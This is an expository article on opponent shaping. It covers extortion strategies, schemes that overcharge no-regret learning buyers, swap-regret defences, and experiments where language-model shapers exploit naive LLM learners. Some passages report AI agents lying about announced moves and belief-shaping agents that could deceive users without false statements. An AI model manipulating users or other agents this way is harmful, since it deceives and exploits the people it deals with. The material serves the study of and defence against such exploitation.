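# Opponent shaping and the exploitation of flawed decision-makers: societal risks, dual use and proposed responses

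## What opponent shaping is and when it becomes exploitation

Opponent shaping means choosing actions for their effect on how another agent learns, as well as for their immediate reward. The idea comes from research on programs that learn by trial and error while playing against one another. A program can shape another into cooperating or into paying too much. Researchers use the word "opponent" for convenience, even when the two sides have a lot to gain together.

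*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) describes a case in which a buyer overpays. Suppose a seller's program offers a buyer's program one item per round for 1,200 rounds, and each item is worth 1/2 to the buyer's owner. The item is free for the first 600 rounds and costs 1 in every round after that. The buyer's program uses a common type of learning rule that picks whichever option, buying or passing, has earned more in total so far. By round 600, buying has earned 300 and passing has earned nothing. Each later purchase loses 1/2, but the total for buying stays above zero until the last round, so the program keeps buying. Its owner ends with no net gain, whereas stopping at round 800 would have left 200.

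The seller gave the early items away to influence that running total. In the full example, the item is worth 1/4 to the buyer half of the time, 1/2 a quarter of the time, and 1 otherwise. A seller who prices this way takes in 400 over the 1,200 rounds, compared with 300 at the best fixed price. The buyer's behavior is also plausible. Braverman and colleagues cite an earlier study of advertisers' bids on the search engine Bing, which found most of them consistent with "no-regret" learning, the broad family to which the buyer's rule belongs.

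### Agents, principals and learners

An *agent* is a program or person that chooses actions to pursue a goal. Its *principal* is the person or organisation it acts for, who gains or loses by its choices. The buying program is an agent and its owner is the principal. Someone who shops for himself is both.

A *learner* is an agent that changes its behaviour in response to the results of past interactions, whether or not it is still being trained. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained a neural network against a wide range of partners and then froze its weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The frozen network still adapted to each new partner within a 100-round game by reading the record of play so far. A second agent, trained against it, learned to use that adaptation to draw it into lopsided cooperation.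 Language models adapt within a conversation in much the same way, so an AI agent whose weights never change after release can still be a learner.

A *naive learner* is a learner that treats the other agents as a fixed part of its surroundings. A *shaper* is the agent that does the shaping (some theory papers call it the optimizer). The difference fits in one line of notation, which Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced along with the first shaping algorithm. Write $V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2)$ for what agent 1 earns when the two agents play with settings $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. A naive learner adjusts $\theta_1$ to raise $V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2)$, as if $\theta_2$ will stay where it is. The shaper adjusts $\theta_1$ to raise

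$$V_1(\theta_1,\ \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2),$$

where $\Delta\theta_2$ is the change that agent 2's own learning is about to make. That change depends partly on how agent 1 plays, which gives agent 1 a handle on it. An agent that merely predicted $\Delta\theta_2$ and prepared its best reply would be forecasting. A shaper tries to move it.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Most of the research uses one small game in which two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect, then play again. In each cell, player A's payoff comes first.

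| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates with probability $p$, A earns an average of $3p$ by cooperating and $4p + (1-p) = 3p + 1$ by defecting. Defecting is better by 1 whatever $p$ is, so a learner that takes $p$ as given gradually learns to defect. The same is true for B, so both end up earning 1 per round, although each would have earned 3 if both had cooperated.

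Repeating the game ought to encourage cooperation. If B plays tit-for-tat, copying A's previous move, then defecting earns A 4 once and 1 thereafter, so steady cooperation is the better plan. But two learners that start out playing at random seldom reciprocate in this way, and neither accounts for how its own behaviour trains the other. Foerster and colleagues found that such pairs learn to defect with high probability. Language models also learn to defect. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained two copies of a small model, Gemma 2, as naive learners on the payoffs above, and each finished with 1.00 per round. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, found the same greedy play in several open models across three different games, although the models had started out inclined to cooperate.

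Learning programs tend strongly toward mutual defection, but they can sometimes learn to cooperate. Q-learners are programs that keep a running estimate of what each action is worth. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) proves that a Q-learner playing against its own copy can move from constant defection to cooperation, provided its starting estimates are optimistic enough. The copy matters because two players who share one set of estimates tend to make the same move, so they mostly compare joint cooperation with joint defection. In the simulations of *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022), Q-learners without memory of past play defected when cooperation offered little and often cooperated, though intermittently, when it offered a lot.

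### Where defective decisions come from

*Defective decision-making* is a predictable way of choosing that serves the agent's principal worse than an available alternative. "Defective" here is unrelated to "defecting" in the prisoner's dilemma, and in the experiment described below, the victim's defective decision is to cooperate.

One source is a predictable learning rule. The seller in the opening case doesn't need to inspect the buyer's code, because the scheme works on any buyer that goes by running totals. The general version doesn't depend on what the item is worth to the buyer.

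A learner can also be exploited because it falsely assumes that others do not adapt. Garcia Segura and colleagues paired a naive learner with a shaper built on the same two-billion-parameter model. The naive learner updated after every game of 20 rounds. The shaper updated only after five such games, using its total score, so that its training could account for how its moves affected the other's learning. Early in training, the shaper cut its cooperation sharply. It then held cooperation at a level that kept the naive learner cooperating, and finally reduced it almost to zero. By the end, the shaper scored 3.96 per round and the naive learner 0.10. The experiment used a single small model choosing between two symbols, so it shows that this kind of exploitation can happen but doesn't measure how often it would.

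These two sources overlap, since a naive learner is usually predictable as well, but a learner that drops the naive assumption can still be predictable. Foerster and colleagues' shaper takes its opponent's learning into account, but does so by a known formula. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduced a shaper that plans over many more of its opponent's updates, and this newer shaper exploited Foerster and colleagues' algorithm too.

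People don't choose by a published update rule, but their errors follow patterns that a program can learn from enough records of their choices. But not every choice that looks irrational is a flaw. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* describes human players who respond to an unfair partner by hurting both themselves and the partner. This looks irrational in a single round, but over a long game it may persuade the partner to treat them more fairly.

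### What shaping is not

Shaping works only through the other side's learning, which distinguishes it from simply being better at a task. A strong chess program beats a weak player whether or not the weak player learns from losing. A rough check for shaping is therefore to stop the other side's learning and see whether the advantage still appears. Garcia Segura and colleagues ran a similar control in which they gave one of two naive learners a richer record of the game so far, without training it across the other's updates. In the prisoner's dilemma, both learners still earned 1.00.

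In the game of Chicken, where two drivers head for each other and the one who swerves does worse, the researchers nearly mistook their control's result for shaping. The better-informed player averaged 2.60 against 1.38. But changing the symbols for the other player's moves changed how that player tended to begin, and the result flipped to 1.00 against 3.00, so the advantage had come from the starting point. A real shaper still beat the same opponent.

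Shaping doesn't require lying either. The seller in the opening case announces no prices, so the buyer's program finds out what an item costs only by bidding for it. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures lying by having each agent write a private plan, announce a move to the group and then act. An agent deceives when its announcement differs from its plan. Lying in this sense doesn't track harm very well. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, groups of five Llama-4-Maverick agents broke their announcements 98.4% of the time and still earned 2.99 each, almost the full cooperative payoff of 3, because they announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one. GPT-5.2 agents broke their announcements about as often but earned 2.00.

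The line between opponent shaping and exploitation is not always clear. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes agents that choose actions for their effect on what an observer believes. It notes that this could make teamwork between people and robots easier, but could also lead to the systematic deception of users. Such an agent could mislead someone without making a false statement.

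Collusion differs from exploitation in who is harmed. When two sellers' programs learn to keep prices high, both sellers gain and their customers lose. When a shaper exploits a learner, the learner's own principal loses. A shaper might well lead a rival into colluding on high prices, but if the rival profits, the harm falls on customers rather than on the rival.

### A test for exploitation

*Exploitation* is gaining from another agent's flawed decision-making in a way that harms that agent's principal. The principal is harmed if it ends up worse off than it would have been under an alternative its agent had available.

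An alternative counts as "available" only if the buyer could have followed it without hindsight. As Braverman and colleagues point out, a buyer who sees the price jump cannot tell a new norm from a passing anomaly, so it proves little that quitting at round 600 would have saved the whole 300. But they constructed a learning rule that a buyer can use from the start, without foreknowledge. Under this rule, the buyer compares its play with what it would have done if the item were worth less to it. A buyer who values the item at 1/4 quits at round 800, when its running total reaches zero. A buyer who values it at 1/2 and checks its play against that policy should end with roughly 200 instead of nothing, so the opening case is exploitation.

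The comparison should also hold fixed how the other side responds, rather than the particular moves it made. If those moves are held fixed in the prisoner's dilemma, defecting always looks better by 1 per round, so two players content to cooperate would count as exploiting each other.

One difficulty is that a seller facing the better learning rule would not have kept the same prices. Its best choice would have been a fixed price, and in the full example prices of 1/4, 1/2 and 1 all bring it the same 300. The buyer would keep 300, 150 or nothing respectively, compared with 150 under the free-then-expensive scheme. Braverman and colleagues left open whether a buyer might sometimes do better by being exploitable. The test is narrower, covering only the conduct the agent actually faced.

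The prisoner's dilemma result is clearer. The naive learner earned 0.10 per round, and constant defection guarantees at least 1 against any opponent whatever.

Shaping can also pass the test. Garcia Segura and colleagues tried the stag hunt, a game in which both players do best by hunting a stag together but either can settle for a hare alone. Pairs of naive learners mostly settled for hares and averaged 1.30 each. With a shaper in the pair, both players got about 3.96. Exploitation can also happen without shaping. Piche and colleagues found that greedy agents produced by ordinary training took advantage of the language model GPT-OSS-120B because it was too cooperative. The model lacked what they call robustness against exploitation, which means that an agent stops cooperating once it has evidence that its partner won't cooperate.

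An unequal split doesn't by itself show whether there was exploitation. Under an *extortion strategy*, the victim does best by cooperating, even though the extorter takes the larger share of the gains. If the extorter would never have changed course, the victim had no better reply, so the test finds no exploitation, however unfair the bargain. If the extorter would have yielded to punishment, which Lu and colleagues consider possible, the victim could have held out instead, and the test finds exploitation.

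### Dual use and the evidence on harm

A method is *dual use* if it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Lu and colleagues' algorithm learns to extort its partner when it is rewarded for its own score. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation article, the same algorithm leads its partners into full cooperation when it is rewarded for the average score of all players.

How much harm to expect is an empirical question, and the evidence ranges from abstract to concrete. The most abstract evidence is proofs, which apply to every learner that fits their assumptions, including learners that nobody has deployed. Some proofs identify rules that a shaper cannot manipulate. Simulations in which researchers train agents to shape other learners are more concrete, followed by experiments in which programs steer real people's choices, and then markets in which AI agents bargain on people's behalf.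 The most concrete evidence comes from the pricing and trading programs that firms already run with real money, though outsiders can seldom see their code.

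## What has been proved about exploiting a predictable learner

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that some simple strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can force the other player to accept an unfair share, which game theorists had generally assumed was impossible. Each strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Later proofs cover other games and learners of the kind that bid in online auctions.

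### Extortion in the prisoner's dilemma

The payoffs are the same as before. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. The second column gives the probability that the shaper cooperates after each outcome of the last round. C means cooperate, D means defect, and the shaper's move is listed first.

| Last round | Chance that shaper cooperates next | Change from its last move | Shaper's payoff − 1 | Victim's payoff − 1 |
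|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 0.8 | −0.2 | 2 | 2 |
| CD | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | 3 |
| DC | 0.3 | +0.3 | 3 | −1 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third column counts cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. After CC, for example, the shaper has just cooperated and will do so again with probability 0.8, an expected change of −0.2. The probabilities look arbitrary, but in every row

$$\text{change} = \tfrac{1}{20}\big[(\text{shaper's payoff} - 1) - 3\,(\text{victim's payoff} - 1)\big].$$

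Over a long game the changes average out to zero, because the shaper's rate of cooperation can't rise or fall forever. The right-hand side must then average zero as well. Writing $s$ for the shaper's average payoff and $v$ for the victim's, this gives

$$s - 1 = 3\,(v - 1).$$

The shaper gains three times as much over mutual defection as the victim does. Other extortion strategies replace the 3 with another number $\chi$ (chi), the extortion factor, and the 1/20 with any positive number small enough to keep all four probabilities between 0 and 1. Press and Dyson derived the relation using determinants, but the calculation above makes it easier to see why the victim can't escape. The relation holds however the victim chooses, so a longer memory or a rapidly changing strategy doesn't help.

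If the victim always cooperates, the shaper cooperates in a fraction $x$ of rounds, where $x = 0.8x + 0.3(1-x)$, so $x = 0.6$. The victim earns $0.6 \times 3 = 1.8$ per round and the shaper earns $0.6 \times 3 + 0.4 \times 4 = 3.4$.

The victim might hope to do better by defecting now and then. To see that it can't, add up three times the shaper's payoff plus the victim's. The total is 12 in any round where the victim cooperates and 4 in any round where it defects, whatever the shaper does. If the victim defects in a fraction $d$ of rounds, then $3s + v = 12 - 8d$, and combining this with the enforced relation gives

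$$v = 1.8 - 0.8d, \qquad s = 3.4 - 2.4d.$$

Defecting raises the victim's immediate payoff by 1, but it makes the shaper less cooperative afterwards, and the victim loses more than it gained. Its best reply is to cooperate every time.

A shaper can earn more by raising $\chi$, but only up to a limit. Against a fully cooperative victim it earns $(11\chi + 1)/(3\chi + 1)$, which approaches 11/3, or about 3.67, as the victim's payoff falls towards 1. The victim can always get at least 1 by defecting throughout, and since $3s + v$ never exceeds 12, a shaper that leaves its victim with at least 1 can't earn more than 11/3. Near that limit, the victim has almost no reason to cooperate.

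Because of this ceiling, no fixed extortion strategy could have produced the result in Garcia Segura and colleagues' experiment, where the language-model shaper earned 3.96 and its victim earned 0.10. An extorter offers fixed terms that its opponent gains by accepting, whereas that shaper profited from a learner that had not yet adapted to the shaper's play.

Extortion can still steer a learner. Press and Dyson simulated a victim that kept making small changes to its strategy, each raising its own score. They used an extortion factor of 5 and slightly different payoffs, giving a lone defector 5 rather than 4. In every run they tried, the victim ended up cooperating fully and scored 1.59 per round, while the shaper scored 3.94, but they had no proof that this always happens.

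They also found strategies that fix the victim's score. With the payoffs here, a shaper that cooperates with probability 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 after CC, CD, DC and DD holds the victim to an average of exactly 2, whatever the victim does. Other probabilities can fix the victim's score anywhere from 1 to 3, but no comparable strategy lets a player fix its own score. A shaper could switch slowly between strategies that fix different scores to reward any habit it chose, such as an arbitrary pattern in the victim's last 1,000 moves, whether or not the habit was good for the victim.

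Extortion has two weaknesses. First, a victim can hold out against a shaper that might relent, and by the formulas above each refusal lowers the shaper's payoff by three times as much as the victim's. Second, extorters do badly against each other. When two of them meet, each demands a surplus several times the other's, and both demands can be met only if both players earn 1. Extorters in an evolving population might avoid this problem by recognising whom they are playing, but *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything* (2012) argues that this advantage would be short-lived, because opposing strategies would evolve to counteract the recognition.

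### Regret and the Stackelberg value

Extortion works only if the victim learns that its own moves affect how the extorter treats it later. Many learning programs don't account for this, because they score each action by what it would have earned against the moves the other side actually made. In the prisoner's dilemma, such a program soon settles on defection, which protects it from extortion. In other games, the same scoring method leaves it open to a different kind of manipulation.

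The standard measure of such a program is *regret*: how much more it would have earned by always playing its single best action. If the shaper plays $a_1, \dots, a_T$ over $T$ rounds, the learner plays $b_1, \dots, b_T$, and $u(a,b)$ is the learner's payoff, then

$$\text{Regret} = \max_b \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(a_t, b) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(a_t, b_t).$$

A "no-regret" rule is one whose regret grows more slowly than $T$, so that regret per round shrinks towards zero against any opponent. Picking the action with the highest total payoff so far is not a no-regret rule. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) gives a sequence of payoffs on which this rule earns nothing, although playing either of its two actions throughout would have earned a payoff in about half the rounds. Adding randomness fixes this. For example, the multiplicative weights rule chooses each action with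 a probability that grows exponentially with the action's total payoff. With three actions and 10,000 rounds, a well-tuned version has an expected regret per round of at most about 2% of the largest possible payoff. Much of the rule's appeal is that it needs no information about the opponent.

Multiplicative weights is also *mean-based*, a term that Braverman and colleagues introduced. A rule is mean-based if it almost never picks an action whose total is far below another's. Formally, if action $i$'s total is more than $\gamma T$ below action $j$'s, the rule picks $i$ with probability at most $\gamma$, where $\gamma$ shrinks to zero as the game gets longer. The overcharged buyer in the opening case is a simplified mean-based learner.

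The benchmark for a shaper is the *Stackelberg value*, the most it can earn by committing to one fixed strategy, possibly a random mixture, to which the other side replies optimally. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved that a shaper can earn arbitrarily close to this value per round against any no-regret learner, provided that none of the learner's actions is redundant. The shaper adjusts its Stackelberg strategy slightly so that the reply it wants beats every other reply by a fixed margin. Any other reply then adds to the learner's regret, so a no-regret learner can choose other replies in only a small share of rounds.

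By the earlier test this isn't exploitation, since the learner is replying about as well as anyone could to a fixed strategy. Deng and colleagues showed that a shaper that changes its play over time still can't gain a lasting per-round advantage over the Stackelberg value if the learner has only two actions, or if the two sides' payoffs always add up to the same amount. Smaller gains remain possible when the payoffs have a constant sum. For example, a penalty taker facing a goalkeeper who learns by a known formula can profit from the goalkeeper's adjustments, but Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Noise Shapes the Surplus*, explain that the goalkeeper's regret limits the total. The extra gain can grow with the square root of the number of kicks, so the gain per kick shrinks toward zero.

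### A game that fools the learner

With three actions, the protection no longer holds. Deng and colleagues constructed the game below, in which the shaper picks the row and the learner picks the column. Each cell lists the shaper's payoff first. The 0.02 could be any small positive number.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 0.02 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

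The shaper gets 2 when it plays Down and the learner plays Right. But if it commits to playing Down more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Mid, and the shaper loses 2 per round. If it commits to playing Down half the time or less, it averages at most 0 when the learner plays Right, and it always gets 0 when the learner plays Left. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

The shaper could play Up for 500 rounds and Down for the next 500. In each round, the learner plays whichever action would have earned the most in total so far.

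| | Left | Mid | Right | Learner's next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After round 500 | 10 | −500 | 0 | Left |
| After round 510 | 0 | −490 | 0 | Right |
| After round 1,000 | −490 | 0 | 0 | |

For the first 510 rounds the learner plays Left and the shaper earns nothing. For the remaining 490 the learner plays Right and the shaper earns 2 each time, for a total of 980, or an average of nearly 1 per round over the whole game. Mid is the learner's best reply throughout the second half, but its total payoff fell so far behind in the first 500 rounds that it catches up with Right only at the very end. A real mean-based rule shifts more gradually than this one, but Deng and colleagues proved that the delays reduce the shaper's total by only a share that shrinks toward zero as the game gets longer.

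The learner's regret is zero because it earned 0 overall (10 from Left, then a loss of 10, then nothing from Right) and no single action would have earned more. Yet in the last 490 rounds it could have earned 490 by playing Mid wherever it played Right. Ordinary regret misses this loss because it compares the learner's earnings only with those from playing one action for the whole game. Swap regret, a stricter measure, counts it. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) proved that in games like this, a learner is protected exactly when its swap regret is low.

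Whether the learner was harmed depends on what its result is compared with. It earned 490 less than it could have against the moves it faced. But if the shaper had stuck to its Stackelberg strategy, playing Up and Down equally often, the learner would have earned 0 anyway. Deng and colleagues' theorem is about the shaper's gain, which needn't come at the learner's expense. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024), in *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games*, note that it often does, but also cite work on contracts in which both sides do better when the learner uses a manipulable rule.

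Their own theorem is more relevant to harm. They proved that in large classes of games, multiplicative weights and related learning rules are *dominated*, meaning that some other rule would leave the learner at least as well off against every possible shaper and much better off against at least one. Using these rules in those games is therefore flawed decision-making, even when the learner's principal does not know what the other side wants.

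### Sellers and learning buyers

The opening case, where the buyer could only buy or pass, is consistent with the result about two actions. When every item is worth 1/2 to the buyer, the free-then-expensive scheme earns the seller 600 over 1,200 rounds, the same as a fixed price of 1/2 would. The scheme beats a fixed price only in the full example, where the item's value changes from round to round and the seller can't see it.

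Even there, a seller can take more than the scheme's 400. Braverman and colleagues proved that the seller can get close to 600, the full value of the items to the buyer. The seller offers several possible bids, each a bargain at first and a bad deal later. It times the changes so that the buyer keeps purchasing at every value and ends with almost no net gain. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to several mean-based buyers competing for the same item.

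An auction like this would look very odd, and it works only on buyers who will bid more than the item is worth to them. Braverman and colleagues therefore also studied buyers who never overbid. With these buyers, the seller's best scheme is a much more ordinary auction in which the highest bidder pays its bid and the minimum price drops over time.

Suppose that a bid of 1/2 always wins, while a bid of 1/4 wins only after round 400. A buyer with a value of 1 gains 1/2 per round from the higher bid. From round 401 the lower bid would gain 3/4 per round, but its total doesn't catch up until round 1,200, so the buyer keeps paying twice what it needs to. The seller takes in 350, which is less than the 400 or 600 above but more than the 300 from a fixed price.

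This is the version that should concern advertisers, because search engines generally don't publish how they set minimum prices. Braverman and colleagues point out that even when only one advertiser bids on a phrase, such as a new company's own name, the seller may adjust the minimum in response to past bids. They cite only anecdotal evidence that the minimums in such auctions change over time, which is far from showing that any search engine uses a scheme like theirs.

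### Misleading one's own agent

A user can also steer a rival's learner without writing a shaping algorithm. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, studied users who enter their costs or values into a learning agent that plays for them. Although each agent minimises regret for its owner, a user may gain by misreporting, because the report changes how the agent plays and the other agents adapt to that.

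In one example, two firms' agents decide how much to produce. Each unit costs 1/2 to make, and the market price is 1 minus the total quantity. If both firms report their costs honestly to their agents, each agent settles on producing 1/6 and each firm earns 1/36. If one firm instead tells its agent that a unit costs only 3/8, that agent raises production to 1/4, which is too much given the firm's true costs. The rival's agent responds by cutting production to 1/8. The dishonest firm's profit rises to 1/32, and the honest firm's falls to 1/64.

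If both firms misreport in this way, each ends up reporting 2/5 and earning only 1/50. Their customers benefit, because the price falls from 2/3 to 3/5. In a different game that Kolumbus and Nisan analyse, both users do better by misreporting than by being honest. They also find that when the winner of an auction pays the second-highest bid, a user can gain by misreporting to a learning agent, even though a person bidding directly should bid honestly. When the winner pays their own bid, people bidding directly normally bid less than the item is worth to them, but users of learning agents do best to tell their agents the truth.

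### How far the assumptions hold in practice

These proofs assume, to varying degrees, that the shaper knows the payoffs, that the game lasts many rounds and that the learner follows a known type of rule. Online advertising comes closest to meeting all three.

A learner's payoffs are the hardest thing to know from outside, and a shaper that doesn't know them may have to experiment for a very long time. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (Handina, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that finding a near-Stackelberg strategy against some mean-based learners takes a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of actions available to the shaper. The paper then shows that, in a large set of games, an accurate simulator of the learner reduces this to a manageable number. That favours whoever holds the most data. An advertising platform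 often has its customers' stated goals because they enter them on its website. It can also infer their values from their bids. Hartline describes a method that finds the values at which a bidder's record would show little regret. The lower the bidder's regret, the narrower the range of possible values, so a bidder that learns well also reveals more about its values.

Even complete knowledge doesn't make it easy to find the best scheme. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman, 2025) proved that no efficient algorithm can always find a near-optimal plan against multiplicative weights unless P = NP, which would mean that many seemingly intractable problems have efficient solutions. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extended this to a wide range of mean-based rules. These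 results give a learner's principal little protection, because they concern the hardest games and a shaper can profit without finding the best plan. The schemes in this section needed only a switch halfway through or a falling minimum price.

Advertising auctions also run for many rounds, unlike one-off purchases and short negotiations. The length matters because the gains from these schemes come late. If the buyer in the opening case had left after round 600, the seller would have given away 600 items and gained nothing in return. In the three-action game, a shaper whose opponent quits at the halfway point has earned 0.

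Hartline reports that regular bidders in advertising auctions often produce cyclical bids that look algorithmic and don't match a standard equilibrium. A shaper doesn't need to see the learner's code if it can tell that the rule is mean-based. Sometimes it can know more than that, because the platform often provides the bidding agent itself, as Kolumbus and Nisan observe. They expect other companies to offer better agents if the platform's own agent serves the auctioneer too well. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis proved that, in zero-sum games, a shaper who knows the update rule can often still profit when the learner works from imprecise estimates, such as estimated click rates.

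Many real bidding agents have a budget, which the classic theorems leave out. Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos (2026), in *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games*, explain that no learner with a budget can guarantee low regret against every opponent, because it can't know whether to spend now or save for later. Large advertising platforms instead multiply each bid by a single number, which they raise after underspending and lower after overspending. In earlier work, the same researchers proved that the simplest controller that does this is *non-manipulable*, meaning that a shaper gains nothing in the long run beyond a budgeted version of the Stackelberg value. The proof applies to auctions where the winner pays the second-highest bid, and it needs a mild assumption about how bidders' values vary. Platforms can use more elaborate controllers, so the result doesn't guarantee that any particular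 product is safe from manipulation, but it suggests that the auction theorems overstate the danger to advertisers who bid this way.

The theory applies less directly to language-model agents, because they follow no stated update rule and none of these proofs shows that they behave like mean-based learners. Experiments are needed to determine whether a shaper can exploit them.

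## Learning rules that cannot be manipulated, and their limits

The shaper in the three-action game profited because the learner judged each action by its total over the whole game. A principal can prevent this by choosing a rule that keeps *swap regret* low. Swap regret is how much more a learner would have earned by replacing each action, wherever it played that action, with its best substitute. In the earlier notation,

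$$\text{Swap regret} = \max_{\pi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(a_t, \pi(b_t)) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(a_t, b_t),$$

where $\pi$ is any list of substitutions, such as "play Mid instead of Right and leave the rest alone". Ordinary regret considers only lists that replace every action with the same one.

The table groups the 1,000 rounds of that game by the action the learner played. The last three columns show what each action would have earned in those rounds.

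| Learner's action | Shaper's moves | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left (510 rounds) | 500 Up, 10 Down | 0 | −490 | 0 |
| Right (490 rounds) | 490 Down | −490 | 490 | 0 |

Ordinary regret compares the 0 that the learner earned with the total of each column, and no column totals more than 0. Swap regret instead uses the best entry in each row, and these add up to 490, which the learner missed by playing Right instead of Mid.

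A standard conversion turns any ordinary no-regret rule into one with low swap regret. The learner runs a separate copy of the rule for each action, and the copy assigned to Right learns what to play in the rounds where the learner would otherwise have played Right. Hartline explains that when the learner switches to Right, a new count starts. After one round of Down, that count is −1 for Left, 1 for Mid and 0 for Right, so Mid becomes attractive immediately instead of at the end of the game. From then on, the shaper loses 2 every round it keeps playing Down.

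### Why the shaper can't beat the Stackelberg value

Deng and colleagues proved that no scheme works in the long run against a learner with low swap regret. In their proof, they sort the rounds by the learner's action, as in the table.

In the rounds where the learner played Right, the shaper played some mixture of Up and Down. If the learner has almost no swap regret, then either Right is close to its best reply to that mixture or these rounds are too few to matter. The shaper could also have drawn the learner's best reply by committing to that mixture from the start, so its average payoff over these rounds can't exceed the Stackelberg value, which is the most that any such commitment can earn. The same is true of the rounds where the learner played Left or Mid, and therefore of the whole game.

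In this game that value is 0, so the shaper cannot make its earlier profit of nearly 1 per round. The argument does not depend on the order of the shaper's moves, so no schedule of bargains followed by bad deals can help.

The argument also explains why two-action learners were safe with ordinary regret. With two actions, a learner can replace the first with the second, replace the second with the first, or swap them. Each replacement is the same as playing a single action throughout, which ordinary regret covers. The gain from the swap is the sum of the gains from the two replacements.

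Low swap regret is also necessary for a no-regret rule to be non-manipulable, as Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025) state in *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*. This holds for ordinary two-player games, in which each side picks from a fixed list of actions and neither has private information. If a shaper can push a learner into a pattern of play with lasting swap regret, then there is some set of payoffs under which that pattern earns a shaper more than its Stackelberg value. The learner may never meet anyone with those payoffs, but it can't rely on that if it doesn't know what the other side wants.

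### Private information and several stages

A bidder in an advertising auction chooses a plan that assigns a bid to each value the item might have. With ten possible values and ten possible bids, there are ten billion plans, so running a separate copy of a learning rule for each one is impractical. Bargaining and poker raise the same problem, because a plan has to cover every stage the game might reach.

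The meaning of swap regret also becomes unclear. Suppose an item may have a low or a high value to the bidder, who bids aggressively half the time in each case. This could be an even mix of "always aggressive" and "never aggressive", or an even mix of "aggressive only when the value is low" and "aggressive only when the value is high". The effect of substituting one plan for another depends on which mix the bidder is assumed to have used.

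Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues resolve this with a measure called *profile swap regret*, which depends only on the average record of play. A record has zero profile swap regret if it could be a weighted average of situations in which the shaper stuck to one strategy and the learner replied optimally. They proved that a learner in these richer games cannot be manipulated if and only if it keeps this measure low, provided it can see the shaper's moves. A learner that sees only what its own plans would have earned must meet a stricter condition.

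Efficient algorithms can keep profile swap regret low, but computing it from a finished record is NP-hard, which makes it difficult to audit a learner this way. The original algorithm was slow and complicated. Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues (2026) developed a much simpler one in *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability*, though it relies on a preparatory step that may be slow. Protection in these games is therefore becoming more practical, but an off-the-shelf no-regret rule does not provide it.

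### Several learners at once

All of this concerns one learner facing one shaper. An online marketplace has many sellers, and its owner can study all of their pricing programs. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) proves that a shaper can manipulate a group of learners even if each has low swap regret.

In their example, a shaper and two learners each choose 0 or 1. Each learner earns 1 if it matches the shaper, and the shaper earns 1 if the learners differ from each other. If the shaper always plays 1, both learners soon play 1 and the shaper earns nothing. The shaper does much better by flipping a fair coin every round. But after 10,000 flips, one side of the coin is typically ahead by about 100. Both learners have seen the same flips, so they lean the same way and differ slightly less than half the time.

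The shaper can avoid this by alternating 0, 1, 0, 1. The counts of 0s and 1s never differ by more than one, so each learner keeps choosing almost at random, independently of the other. The learners' choices differ in almost exactly half of the rounds, which is more than any fixed strategy achieves.

The proof guarantees an advantage of only about 0.00001 per round, but this advantage doesn't shrink as the game gets longer. The learners aren't obviously worse off, since each matches the shaper about half the time, as it would against a fair coin. The example therefore shows that protecting each learner individually is not enough to protect them jointly, but it doesn't show that the learners' principals lose much as a result.

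If the learners could share a secret source of random numbers, they could act as a single player and the two-player results would apply. But competing sellers have little reason to trust each other with such a secret, and the law often restricts what they may share. Collina and colleagues found a method that works without a shared secret. In every round, each learner computes the same Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies that are all best replies to one another) of a specially constructed game and plays its own part. If one learner abandons the method, the others can detect that their payoffs have drifted from what they expected and switch to rules that protect them individually.

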